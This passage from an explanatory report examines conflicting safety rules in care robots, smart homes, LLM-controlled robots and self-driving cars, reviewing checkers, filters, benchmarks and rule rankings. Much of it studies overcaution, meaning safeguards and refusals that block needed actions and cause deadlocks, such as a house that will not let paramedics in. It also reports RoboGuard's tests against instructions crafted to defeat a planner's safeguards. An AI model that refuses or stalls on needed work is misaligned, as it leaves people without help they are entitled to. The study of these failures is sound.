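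The other checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines all the rules together by turning them into logical formulas about events and their times. The smoke rule becomes "for every alarm at time *t*, there is a call at some time from *t* to *t* + 2". The fall rule, for a person who refuses, becomes "for every fall at time *u*, there is no call from *u* to *u* + 4". A solver then searches for times that make all the formulas true. If the alarm comes one minute after the fall, the call must come between *u* + 1 and *u* + 3 but not between *u* and *u* + 4, which is impossible. The solver proves this, and the tool uses the proof to highlight the clauses that caused the conflict.

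An example adapted from Feng and colleagues shows what a comparison of pairs can miss. Suppose a robot has three duties:

- After a fall, it must call support within 10 minutes.
- After calling support, it must leave the user within 15 minutes.
- After a fall, it must stay with the user for at least 30 minutes.

The robot can comply with any two of these rules. With only the last two, for instance, it could put off the call for more than 15 minutes. With all three, it has to leave by minute 25 but may not leave before minute 30.

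Checking the whole set of rules can also reveal defects other than conflict. The definitions of these defects use traces, which are records of events and measures with their times. Let *L* be the set of all traces that comply with every rule.

| Defect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A rule's trigger can occur in a situation from which every continuation breaks some rule | The fall rule and the smoke rule |
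| Redundancy | Removing a rule adds no trace to *L* | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request", when other rules already ensure that the robot opens them within 20 |
| Insufficiency | *L* contains a trace with behaviour that the designers want to prevent | The robot reports a fire but never warns the user, which the two emergency rules allow |
| Over-restrictiveness | *L* contains no trace with behaviour that the designers need | The robot stays with a fallen user for 30 minutes, when it has to leave by minute 25 |

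A conflict is vacuous if it arises every time the rule is triggered, and situational if it arises only in particular circumstances. For emergencies, over-restrictive rules matter as much as conflicting ones. Checking for over-restrictiveness would catch the midnight door rule, for example, but only if someone had listed the paramedics' entry as something the house must allow.

According to *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), designers should resolve conflicts before they test for insufficiency or over-restrictiveness. As long as the smoke and fall rules conflict, *L* contains no trace in which a user falls and refuses help and the alarm sounds a minute later, so a search of *L* for dangerous behaviour would miss any danger in that situation.

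Situational conflicts are the hardest to detect because the solver has to find a past for which every possible future fails. LEGOS-SLEEC uses a shortcut: it looks for a required action whose whole time window is covered by one or more bans. The conflicts it finds this way are real, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it misses those in which no response is directly blocked. A rule set that passes this check may therefore still have situational conflicts.

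### Results from 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, including ALMI, a robot that helps people dress, a hospital triage system and software that makes driverless cars give way to emergency vehicles. Teams that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and engineers wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before the test. The tool took less than a minute per project on a laptop.

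It found no vacuous conflicts, which suggests that the manual review had caught the obvious contradictions, but it did find 20 situational conflicts that the reviewers had missed. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its project, so it would arise only in narrow circumstances. The rules on emergency vehicles had four such conflicts, ALMI's had three, and those for a system that monitors drivers' attention had eight. The attention system's rules were also over-restrictive in two ways, each of which prevented the system from serving one of its main purposes.

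The most common defect was insufficiency, with 38 cases. The usual repair is a new or stricter rule. Across all defects, the teams added a rule in 60% of their repairs and removed one in only 10%. Each added rule could create a new conflict, so the designers need to rerun the checks afterwards.

The published defect counts differ. The results by project add up to 68 genuine defects, while the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the tool, reports 40 for the same number of rules. None of these is a rate for working systems, because many of the projects were still at the design or prototype stage, and the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the study, although they worked separately from the tool's developers.

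People who write rules also need to understand the tool's warnings to act on them. An early version reported each conflict by listing every measure at every moment, and most of these were irrelevant. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the list to the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. They then asked a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer to resolve defects with both versions. All four worked faster with the new one, but this is weak evidence because each person had different projects for each version and the new version also autocompleted rules.

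### Household rules that interact through a plug or a sensor

The designers of a care robot can at least gather its rules in one document, but in a smart home, different family members may add rules over several years, through apps from different manufacturers. Most of these are trigger-action rules, which specify an event, often a condition, and a command: "when motion is detected in the hall, if it is night, switch on the light".

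The simplest conflicts occur when two rules send opposite commands to one device. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) distinguishes several patterns, including one rule overriding the effect of another or interrupting an action that another has started. Software can find direct contradictions by comparing the text of the rules.

Other rules interfere with each other even though they never mention the same device. *TAPFixer* (2024) describes a light that switches on and makes the room bright enough to trigger a second rule, "if the brightness is high, turn off the light", so the light flickers. In another example, a resident who comes home late disturbs a safety rule that works only in sleep mode.

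*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives examples with more serious results. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner sets off a motion sensor in the entrance hall. Under one rule, motion means somebody is at home, and another rule unlocks the front door when somebody is at home during the day, so the door unlocks while the flat is empty. In another example, an energy-saving rule turns off a smart plug at night and cuts the power to a security camera that a different rule has switched on.

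The text of these rules contains no contradiction, so a checker can find the problem only if it has the information that vacuum cleaners trigger motion sensors and that this camera gets its power from that plug.

### How SHACR finds conflicts, and how well

Marghalani and colleagues built SHACR to supply such facts. It stores a home as a graph, a network in which rooms, devices, sensor readings and rules are points and their relationships are links. The most important links record physical effects, such as the link from the vacuum cleaner's movement to the motion sensor's reading. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the part of the graph for one flat and looks for three kinds of conflict:

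- logical conflicts, in which two rules give one device opposite commands;
- semantic conflicts, in which one rule changes something like temperature or smoke level and so triggers another;
- physical conflicts, which pass through a longer chain of devices, as with the vacuum cleaner and the door.

SHACR explains each conflict to the resident and proposes a repair, which it applies only if the resident approves. It then rechecks the two rules involved, but this would not show whether the repair had created a conflict with a third rule.

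The test used a simulated building with 70 flats and 203 rules. The rules came from public examples for two popular home-automation platforms and were adapted where necessary. By the paper's own labels, 88 rules were involved in conflicts: 38 in logical conflicts, 31 in semantic and 19 in physical. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged rules that were in conflict, recall is the share of conflicting rules that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two into one score with a maximum of 1.

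| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoTC², an earlier formal checker | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| VISCR, another earlier checker | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with rule text only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with rule text only | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| SHACR without examples | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SHACR with seven worked examples | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The graph cut the number of wrongly classified rules from 60 to 38 with the same language model and no worked examples. Marghalani and colleagues conclude that structured knowledge matters more than the choice of model. But the comparison doesn't show that the structure itself helped, because the graph also gave the model new facts. A plain list of which device affects which might have helped just as much. Newer language models would probably do better from text alone, since they can infer that a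 vacuum cleaner triggers motion sensors, but no model can deduce from the rules which plug powers the camera.

The score of 0.95 is probably too high for real homes. Four of the seven examples were chosen to correct the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had produced on the same building, and Marghalani and colleagues expect precision to be less than perfect elsewhere. The scores for the earlier checkers are also uncertain, because they had to rebuild both checkers from published descriptions.

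Semantic conflicts were the hardest to find. Without worked examples, SHACR detected only 52% of them, compared with 89% of logical conflicts and 77% of physical ones. This is a serious weakness for emergencies, because many hazards spread through heat, smoke or air. Marghalani and colleagues mention an exit that stays locked during a fire alarm as a possible semantic failure. They do not report how many of the conflicts in their simulated building would have blocked an emergency action.

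The two earlier checkers wrongly flagged rules that unlock a door when smoke is detected, because these contradict the rule that locks it when everyone is out. The contradiction is deliberate, since the smoke rule lets people escape. A resident who trusted the warning and removed the smoke rule to fix the conflict would create a deadlock that the house did not have before. SHACR avoided this false alarm in its best configuration, with the seven examples.

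### How often real homes have such conflicts

In the simulated building, 43% of the rules were involved in a conflict, but this is not an estimate for real homes because the researchers chose the rules, placed the devices and decided what counted as a conflict. Studies of actual users give better, though not conclusive, evidence of how common conflicts are in real homes.

*SAFECHAIN* (2019) asked people how willing they were to use various automation rules, on a scale from 1 to 5, and analysed 79 valid responses. Some of the rules could combine into chains that an attacker might exploit. Participants rated these rules lower than the ordinary ones used for comparison, but the researchers concluded that a large percentage of users might still adopt rules with unintended chained effects. They added that people who share a home may each contribute a rule to such a chain. The study did not examine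 rules that participants had installed, and the researchers designed the chains themselves.

*Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) examined problems that users had met, using 190 forum threads about home automation that two researchers classified independently. It called for better tools to detect and repair faulty rules. Forum threads are good evidence that people have trouble with their rules, but they cannot show how often, because users whose homes work well have little reason to post. The paper also cautions that its sample may not represent all users.

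Measuring the real rate of conflicts would require the installed rules from a random sample of homes, and the position and wiring of every device. Even then, a conflict that arises only when a fall, a refusal and a fire happen within two minutes might exist in thousands of homes for years before it harmed anyone.

### Events and conditions that nobody modelled

A checker can find only those conflicts that its users can express in the events and conditions they have modelled. The care robot's original fall rule, for example, had a measure for assent but none for responsiveness, so it could not distinguish a user who had fainted from one who refused help. If the designers had asked whether the robot could make a call when the user does not assent, the checker would have reported that the 4-minute ban prevented it, as they intended. Someone had to think of the unconscious user before the checker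 could be used to identify the ban as a defect.

The same limit applies to SHACR's graph. Its software derives the links for physical effects from device documentation and the text of the rules, so the graph may not include a lamp that a resident has plugged into a different socket since the last update. The valve logic at Fukushima would also have passed such a check, unless the model had included loss of power as a possible cause of the pipe-break signal.

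A machine can still break rules that are consistent. Calinescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical ALMI design in which engineers had accidentally let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and by the time it has abandoned that task and obtained the user's assent, the 4 minutes allowed for the call have passed. A further tool can find this delay by comparing a model of the robot's behaviour with the rules, but it would miss any delay that the model leaves out, such as one caused by a wheel catching on a rug.

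## Experiments with AI-driven robots under safety rules

A formal check of written rules can reveal a possible conflict, but not how a robot will respond to it. Researchers have begun to test this with real and simulated robots that combine a language model with safety rules. Most of their experiments measure how well the safeguards prevent harm, while fewer measure how often they block useful actions, which matters more for deadlocks.

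### Two errors to count

A safety filter can make two kinds of error. A missed block lets a harmful action through, while a false block stops an action that was harmless or needed. An experiment has to count both, because a filter can avoid either one trivially. Suppose an AI policy proposes 100 actions, 20 of them harmful:

| Filter | Harmful actions let through (of 20) | Other actions blocked (of 80) |
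|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 80 |
| Blocks nothing | 20 | 0 |
| Blocks selectively | 1 | 4 |

The filter that blocks everything scores perfectly in any test that uses only harmful instructions, although its robot can do nothing at all.

A filter can score well on both rates and still cause a deadlock. If one of the 80 other actions is unlocking a door for paramedics, a filter that blocks only that action has a false-block rate of just 1.25%. A test on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform in emergencies, where the two errors may also cause very different amounts of harm.

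### Turning general rules into constraints for one scene

RoboGuard, the plan checker mentioned earlier for its resistance to harmful instructions, adapts its rules to the robot's surroundings (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*). The designer supplies a few general rules and a list of the commands the robot accepts. As the robot explores, it builds a map of places, objects and the routes between them. A language model uses this map to turn the rules, one at a time, into constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. The model does not receive the user's instructions. If the map contains a construction area, "stay away from hazardous areas" might become "never go to the construction area".

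Conventional software then joins the constraints with "and", which produces the same intersection of permitted sets as *P*, and checks the robot's plan against the result. A plan that satisfies every constraint passes unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that complies. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the outcome always satisfies the constraints, but not that the language model wrote the right ones. The method also has no step for resolving a contradiction between two constraints.

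In one trial on a real robot, RoboGuard imposed no constraints at first because the map was empty. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard banned it from driving to that person's location, which stopped it from carrying out an instruction to hit someone. The midnight door rule could not respond to a scene in this way. But RoboGuard uses the scene mainly to determine where its rules apply, not whether to set one aside.

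The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm others and stay away from hazardous areas. The researchers tried seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each. They ran these in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor simulations, and a smaller set on a wheeled robot. The figures below are for instructions designed to defeat the planner's own safeguards:

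| Setting | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | Harmful plans carried out with RoboGuard | Safe tasks completed with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, three general rules | 92.3% | 2.3% | 100% |
| Real robot, same rules | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated disaster response | 97.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Even without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost every time the researchers plainly asked for the same harmful behaviour, so the results measure protection against deliberate misuse more than against ordinary mistakes. The remaining failures came from missing constraints, for example when the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be used as a weapon. In the office-building simulations, 4.3% of harmful plans got through when the model reasoned step by step, compared with 12.8% when it did not.

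The perfect score on safe tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the tasks, such as inspecting a plant, counting chairs or finding somewhere to sit, fit easily within the rules. The real robot attempted only ten of them. With no false blocks in ten independent trials, the true rate of false blocks could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### "Do not obstruct first responders"

In the disaster trial, the closest to an emergency, Ravichandran and colleagues imagined a robot that helps rescuers find and assist victims. They gave it two rules, "do not obstruct first responders" and "avoid hazardous areas". Its safe tasks included triaging the people in the building, looking for a fire near a desk and checking whether rescuers had a clear path. RoboGuard let the robot complete all the safe tasks. It also reduced the rate of harmful plans to block an exit or enter a forbidden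 zone from 97.5% to 2.5%.

The researchers had left out the privacy rule because the robot's main job was to find victims. This prevented a likely conflict, but it required someone to know in advance that the robot was going to a disaster. With a household robot, no one would know in advance about a fire.

The trial does not show what happens when the two remaining rules prevent the robot from helping someone. This could happen if a victim is lying in a hazardous area, or if the robot can treat someone only from a corridor that rescuers need. The simulations varied the positions of people and objects at random, so such a case may have occurred, but the paper does not report one.

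"Do not obstruct" is also difficult to express in logic. The instructions to RoboGuard's language model suggest a formula that lets the robot enter a place as long as it eventually does something other than go there. Because the formula has no deadline, a robot could satisfy it even after standing in a doorway for ten minutes, far too long for a stretcher crew to wait.

### Correcting rules from examples

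RoboGuard reinterprets its rules for each scene but never rewrites them. AutoSpec (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and edits them using records of what an AI system did, each labeled safe or unsafe by people. The rules combine yes-or-no conditions, such as "carrying liquid" or "near a danger zone".

AutoSpec compares the rules' results with the labels. A missed block suggests that a rule is too narrow, and a false block suggests that it is too broad. AutoSpec then looks for conditions that distinguish the missed cases from the wrongly blocked ones, and tries edits. It can add a condition or an exception to narrow a rule, or drop a condition or add a rule to widen coverage. It keeps the edit that scores best and repeats the process. In an example about computer files, a rule blocks destructive commands, including harmless deletions of temporary files. AutoSpec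 adds "unless the file is temporary", which is in effect a defeater learned from examples.

The robot data consist of 100 runs in simulated homes. The tasks come from SafeAgentBench, a collection of safe and hazardous household instructions. Of the 100 runs, 52 are labeled unsafe, for example because the robot carried liquid near electronics.

| Method | Missed blocks (of 52 unsafe runs) | False blocks (of 48 safe runs) |
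|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 35 (67%) | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 4 (8%) | 9 (19%) |
| AutoSpec | 3 (6%) | 4 (8%) |

The expert rules had blocked no safe runs, so they initially needed no exceptions. AutoSpec improved on them by prohibiting more, but this introduced four false blocks. The paper's headline 94% cut in false blocks comes from tests on software agents, not robots.

The table probably overstates AutoSpec's performance. The paper describes these figures as results on separate test data, but the counts add up to all 100 runs, including those AutoSpec learned from. In another test, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and judged the remaining 30%. It caught 88.9% of the unsafe runs, and 80% of the runs it blocked were unsafe. If there were 30 test runs, the most likely counts are 16 unsafe runs caught, two missed, and four of 12 safe runs blocked, which would be a false-block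 rate of one in three. The percentages would also fit nine unsafe runs and two false blocks among 21 safe runs, but a random split of these data would rarely produce so few unsafe runs.

Ten practitioners rated the rules AutoSpec learned 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability, compared with 3.45 for a language model's explanations. A reviewer could therefore notice a dangerous exception before putting it into use, but a missing exception is harder to notice. AutoSpec can learn "unless there is a fire" only if the records include a fire, someone has labelled the rule-breaking response safe, and the software has a condition that detects fire.

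### Repairing a hazard after it occurs

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) introduce "agent incident response" (AIR), which acts after something has gone wrong, whereas a filter acts before a command reaches the motors. Each AIR rule specifies the kind of action that triggers a check, the hazard to look for, and the repair. In one example, a robot pours coffee onto a television that is switched on. Pouring triggers the check, liquid on an appliance counts as the hazard, and the repair is to switch off the appliance and clean up the spill. AIR then ends the original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

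This approach is relevant to emergencies because the rules require a helpful action instead of only forbidding harmful ones. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 250 hazardous SafeAgentBench tasks, with a robot run by the language model GPT-5. The robot caused 143 incidents. AIR detected all of them and repaired about 93%. The paper's results by hazard add up to 134 repairs, but a later comparison gives 92.3%, or 132. When the researchers removed the repair instructions and left the robot to work out its own response, the success rate fell to 81%.

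Detection took about 9 seconds on average and the repair another 22. That may be quick enough for a puddle on the floor, but not for a child walking towards a hot pan. A repair also restores safety but may not undo damage, such as a broken vase.

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe tasks. The researchers designed these tasks to resemble the hazardous ones, for example by replacing a fork in a microwave with a potato. This makes them a better test of false alarms than a task like counting chairs, though the result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The checks also increased the average time for a safe task from 27 seconds to 40.

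The new blocking rules are more worrying because the paper does not report how many safe tasks they would have stopped. In a separate experiment, the robot attempted 100 tasks in three successive rounds while AIR added and refined rules. Incidents fell from 67 to five and then to two, with only 11 blocking rules. The test with the potato does not show how often these rules would block safe actions, because it measured false alarms after an action.

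AIR thus automates the habit of adding a precaution after every incident, with the same risk of narrowing *P*. Suppose a robot spills water and AIR then bans it from pouring water anywhere except into a sink. The ban would prevent another spill, but it would also stop the robot from pouring water on a fire in a wastepaper basket.

### Limiting movement and asking a person

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that controls robots with a language model and sets fixed limits on their movement. The model chooses one action at a time, such as driving to a table or picking up a cup. Before the robot's base moves, a safety filter that the model cannot skip takes a new reading of the free space in four directions. The filter shortens a straight movement that would go too far, and blocks navigation if no direction is clear. When the model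 is unsure, it can ask the user a question and wait for the answer, or send a message without waiting.

The experiments covered only part of this design:

| Part of the design | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Choosing actions one at a time and retrying after failures | 55 trials on a real robot, with the highest success rate among the systems compared at all three levels of difficulty |
| Automatic judgement of whether an action is complete or has failed | 93.3% accuracy at 90 points in recorded runs |
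| Filter that blocks or shortens movements | Design only, with no measured rate of missed or false blocks |
| Asking a person | One demonstration, in which the robot asked which drink to bring because there was no water |
| Halting after repeated failures | Design only |

The software's only errors in judging actions were to mistake 6.7% of failed actions and 13.3% of unfinished ones for successes. In an emergency, a robot with this fault might report that it had opened an exit when the door was still shut, and move on to its next task.

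The movement filter and the option of asking a person could each produce a deadlock. A robot surrounded by fallen furniture may have no clear direction to move, and the filter would then hold it in place even if it were blocking the way out. In the demonstration, the question about drinks had no deadline and the user was there to answer, but a resident lying unconscious on the floor could not reply. Wang and colleagues call the safety design an initial attempt and list force limits and safety around people among the open problems.

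### Benchmarks that count needless refusals

Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks used to compare many systems. Robot benchmarks have often focused on failures to block dangerous actions. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), robots tested on SafeAgentBench rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. The same review describes IS-Bench, where hazards arise during household tasks. Prompting models to reason about safety made them safer on this benchmark, but they completed fewer tasks.

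*MADRA* (2025) measures how often robots refuse safe instructions. Ordinary language-model agents completed roughly 48% to 68% of safe tasks but refused almost no unsafe ones. With one approach that made them more cautious, they refused up to 40% of safe household instructions and completed only 32% of safe tasks. MADRA's method, in which several AI agents debate the risk before the robot acts, rejected 92% of unsafe instructions and completed 73% of safe ones.

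Other researchers have separated outcomes that a simple refusal rate would combine. *RoboSafe* (2025) credits a safeguard for blocking a harmful instruction only if it also gives the correct reason, so indiscriminate blocking scores poorly. *SafeMind* (2025) divides long tasks into those completed safely, completed unsafely and left incomplete. The incomplete group would include both robots that stalled and robots that lacked the skill to finish.

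The side effects of a restriction can also depend on how designers build it in. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares two ways of training simulated robots to refuse unsafe commands. One penalises unsafe behaviour during training, and the other removes forbidden actions from the robot's options, much as a fixed rule does. Both reduced how often the robots obeyed unsafe commands. The penalties made the robots overcautious and less efficient, and damaged people's trust more than removing the actions did.

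The newest benchmarks test for more responses than obeying or refusing. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *EmbodiSafety* from 1,632 test cases with six possible responses: act, refuse, ask for clarification, act within limits, recover without help or call a person. Evaluators can therefore distinguish a robot that should have solved a problem itself from one that should have called for help. *SayDo* (2026) tests frontier models both in chat and in control of a robot. It includes harmless versions of its tasks and safe alternatives to the dangerous action, both of which can reveal needless caution.

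A deadlock can still be scored as correct behaviour if the scoring assumes that the rule is right. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for software agents rather than robots, distinguishes needless refusals from justified ones. Its scoring instructions count a refusal as justified if a policy or an approval requirement supports it. By that standard, the house's refusal to let the paramedics in, described in the opening example, would count as justified.

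### The missing experiment

A limited search turned up no test in which obeying a generally sound rule causes harm, although one may exist. Such an experiment would need emergencies in which the helpful action breaks a rule, together with similar situations in which the robot should obey. For example, a warehouse robot could have a fixed rule never to enter the forklift lane:

| Version | What the robot finds | Best response |
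|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | A parcel is waiting across the lane | Take the longer route around the lane |
| Emergency with a permitted remedy | A worker has collapsed in the lane, and there is an alarm button on the robot's side | Press the button |
| Emergency with a forbidden remedy | A worker has collapsed, the only button is across the lane, and all the forklifts are parked | Cross the lane and press the button |
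| False emergency | Empty overalls are lying in the lane, and the only button is across it | Stay out of the lane |

The third version tests for a deadlock. The other three prevent a robot from scoring well by ignoring the rule whenever there seems to be a reason to. A panel would have to agree on the best responses before the trials. The researchers could use a simulation or a mannequin so that nobody is at risk.

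The researchers should mainly measure how long the robot takes to raise the alarm, rather than how many rules it obeys. They would run every version with and without the lane rule. If the robot raises the alarm promptly only without the rule, the rule caused the delay. The logs should also show that the filter rejected a plan to cross.

Researchers could then use the same scenes to compare four safeguards: a fixed ban, a ban that a language model interprets for the scene, a ban with learned exceptions, and a request to a person. When testing requests, the person should sometimes answer within seconds, sometimes after several minutes, and sometimes not at all.

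Researchers would need about 300 independent emergencies with no false blocks to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard blocks fewer than 1% of needed actions. Running that many trials is feasible in simulation, since the AIR experiment already included 250 household tasks.

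## Ranking rules so that the less important one gives way

The warehouse robot in the proposed experiment could cross the forklift lane if its designers had decided beforehand that helping a collapsed worker matters more than staying out of the lane. Designers build such decisions into a machine by ranking its rules. When two rules conflict, the machine then breaks the less important one instead of stopping.

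### Scoring how badly a rule is broken

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy used rulebooks to specify its cars' behaviour. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the severity of the breach. An outcome includes the paths of the car and all other road users.

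The choice of score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scored every breach as 1, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would get the same score whether or not it slowed down again. Censi and colleagues therefore prefer to score the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still brakes as hard as it can.

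A rulebook has no forbidden outcomes. The planner compares everything the car could physically do and picks the least bad option, even if every option breaks a rule. This resolves contradictions, such as the two distance rules that no speed could satisfy. When a rule forbids the remedy, this method helps only if another rule penalises doing nothing. A house with a rule about keeping the door locked but none about getting help to residents would still keep the paramedics out, because leaving the door locked would break no rule.

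### Comparable, equivalent and incomparable rules

Two rules in a rulebook can be related in one of three ways. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) use the terms below in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. The first and last examples come from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026).

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
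| Comparable | One rule outranks the other | Avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly |
| Equivalent | Both rules have the same rank | Keeping in lane and obeying the speed limit, in one of Xiao and colleagues' examples |
| Incomparable | The order does not relate the two rules | Safety of property and safety of animals |

Designers may merge equivalent rules into a single weighted score, but they have to rank incomparable rules, or declare them equivalent, before they can use the rulebook to trade one against the other.

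The ranking of the rules determines the ranking of the outcomes. Let *r*(*x*) be the score of outcome *x* on rule *r*, where a higher score is worse. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*). So a worse score on one rule is acceptable only in exchange for a better score on a more important one.

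If designers rank all the rules in a single list, trajectories are compared lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. The trajectory that violates the top rule less is better, and the next rule matters only if there is a tie. Searching for the best trajectory under this ranking is called minimum-violation planning.

### An ambulance behind and a solid line beside

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting in a queue on a narrow street when an ambulance comes up behind it. A solid line separates the robotaxi from the oncoming lane, which is empty. A pedestrian is standing on the pavement on the other side. The car has four options, with invented scores on three rules:

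| Option | People: shortfall from a 1 m clearance | Ambulance: delay caused | Line: distance across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 m | 40 s | 0 m |
| Move half a metre over the line | 0 m | 15 s | 0.5 m |
| Move fully aside over the line | 0 m | 0 s | 1.5 m |
| Mount the pavement | 0.4 m | 0 s | 0 m |

Suppose the rules rank people first, the ambulance second and the line third. Mounting the pavement scores 0.4 on the people rule and the other options score zero, so the planner discards the pavement option. The remaining options score 40, 15 and 0 on the ambulance rule, so the car moves fully aside, and the planner does not need the line rule.

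If the lower two rules are swapped, the planner still rules out mounting the pavement, but then compares how far each remaining option crosses the line. Staying put scores zero and wins, so the ambulance waits 40 seconds. If the order were ambulance, line, people, moving fully aside and mounting the pavement would tie on the ambulance rule. Mounting the pavement would then win on the line rule, and the car would pass too close to the pedestrian.

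None of the six possible orders selects the half-metre shift, because a strict order never accepts a small loss on one rule for a large gain on a lower one. Equivalent rules, which share a rank, allow that exchange. Suppose the ambulance and line rules are equivalent and rank below the people rule, and the designers count each metre across the line as 20 seconds of delay. Staying put then scores 40, the half-metre shift 25 and moving fully aside 30, so the car makes the half-metre shift, which has the lowest score. If a metre counts for less than 15 seconds, the car moves fully aside, and if it counts for more than 50, the car stays where it is.

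### A controller that relaxes the lowest rules first

A real car has far more than four options, so it needs to find the best trajectory as well as recognise it. Xiao and colleagues built a controller to do this and tested it further in an extended paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They group rules of equal rank into classes and rank the classes in a single order, so no two rules are incomparable.

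The controller expresses the rules as barrier conditions like those in a safety filter. It then works upwards from the least important class:

1. It looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule.
2. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest class and enforces the rest. Slack variables keep the breach small.
3. If that fails, it relaxes the second-lowest class alone, and then the lowest two together.
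4. Only then does it relax the third-lowest class, first alone and then with combinations of the classes below it.

Physical limits such as maximum braking are never relaxed. Three classes give eight combinations to try, and each further class doubles the number.

Xiao and colleagues tested the controller in three simulated street scenes with eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians ranked highest and a minimum speed ranked lowest, with lane keeping and comfort together just above it. Every scene included a moving vehicle in the next lane. The controller could not satisfy all eight rules in any of them, so it relaxed the minimum speed. The results below assume that it knew everyone's movements in advance:

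| Scene | What the car did | Breach of minimum speed (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One parked vehicle, one pedestrian | Passed slowly | 0.539 |
| Two parked vehicles, two pedestrians | Passed slowly | 0.646 |
| One parked vehicle, two pedestrians, one of whom had just got out of it | Stopped behind the parked vehicle | Not reported |

The same method can be used to evaluate a trajectory that someone else planned. The trajectory fails if the controller can find a better one. All three hand-drawn trajectories in the tests failed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be too strict, since a trajectory fails even if the alternative is only slightly better, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass".

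### When the ranking itself stops the car

In the third scene, the ranking left the car stuck behind a parked vehicle. Stopping there broke only the minimum-speed rule, the least important of the eight, so the controller did not relax lane keeping to steer round the vehicle. Xiao and colleagues called this behaviour undesirable and got the car past by relaxing lane keeping, contrary to their own ranking. The resulting trajectory had a lane-keeping score of only 0.058.

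The problem was worse when the car had to plan as it drove, using sensors with a range of 20 metres. This time it also stopped behind the parked vehicle in the first scene. The researchers moved the parked vehicles slightly in the first two scenes so that the car could pass, and relaxed lane keeping again in the third.

Most traffic rules restrict movement, so a stationary car complies with nearly all of them. If the only rule against stopping ranks last, a controller that relaxes the lowest-ranked rules first will let the car stop before it relaxes any other rule. Xiao and colleagues propose adding a rule, "reach the goal", ranked above lane keeping but below the speed limit and the rule to stay on the drivable area. For a car in an ambulance's way, the equivalent would be a rule against obstructing emergency vehicles, ranked above the rule on lane markings.

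These tests show that the controller can apply a ranking to realistic vehicle motion. There were only three scenes, all simulated and none with an emergency vehicle, so the tests do not show that the ranking usually produces good decisions. The controller was also slow, taking about 0.9 seconds per step on a desktop computer when it planned as it went.

### A faster planner with a looser order

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype planner that updates its plan ten times a second. Most of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It handles all four tiers in one calculation, which penalizes breaking a rule in a higher tier orders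 of magnitude more heavily. The calculation took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104.

The planner gives up a strict order to gain this speed, since its penalties work like the slack weights described earlier. Even collision avoidance is only a heavily weighted preference. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore describe the planner as biased towards the ranking and do not claim that it is formally safe. In each cycle, the planner does record which rules it relaxed and by how much, evidence of a kind that investigators lack for stalled robotaxis.

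They tested the planner on 150 recorded traffic scenes in a simulator. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, its average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded drives. But compliance fell by 2.3 points for the speed limit and 2.1 points for staying on the drivable surface, mainly in scenes where the planner's path differed most from the recording. Other researchers are still working on strict orders, for example in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

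### Fixed priorities among the agents in a smart home

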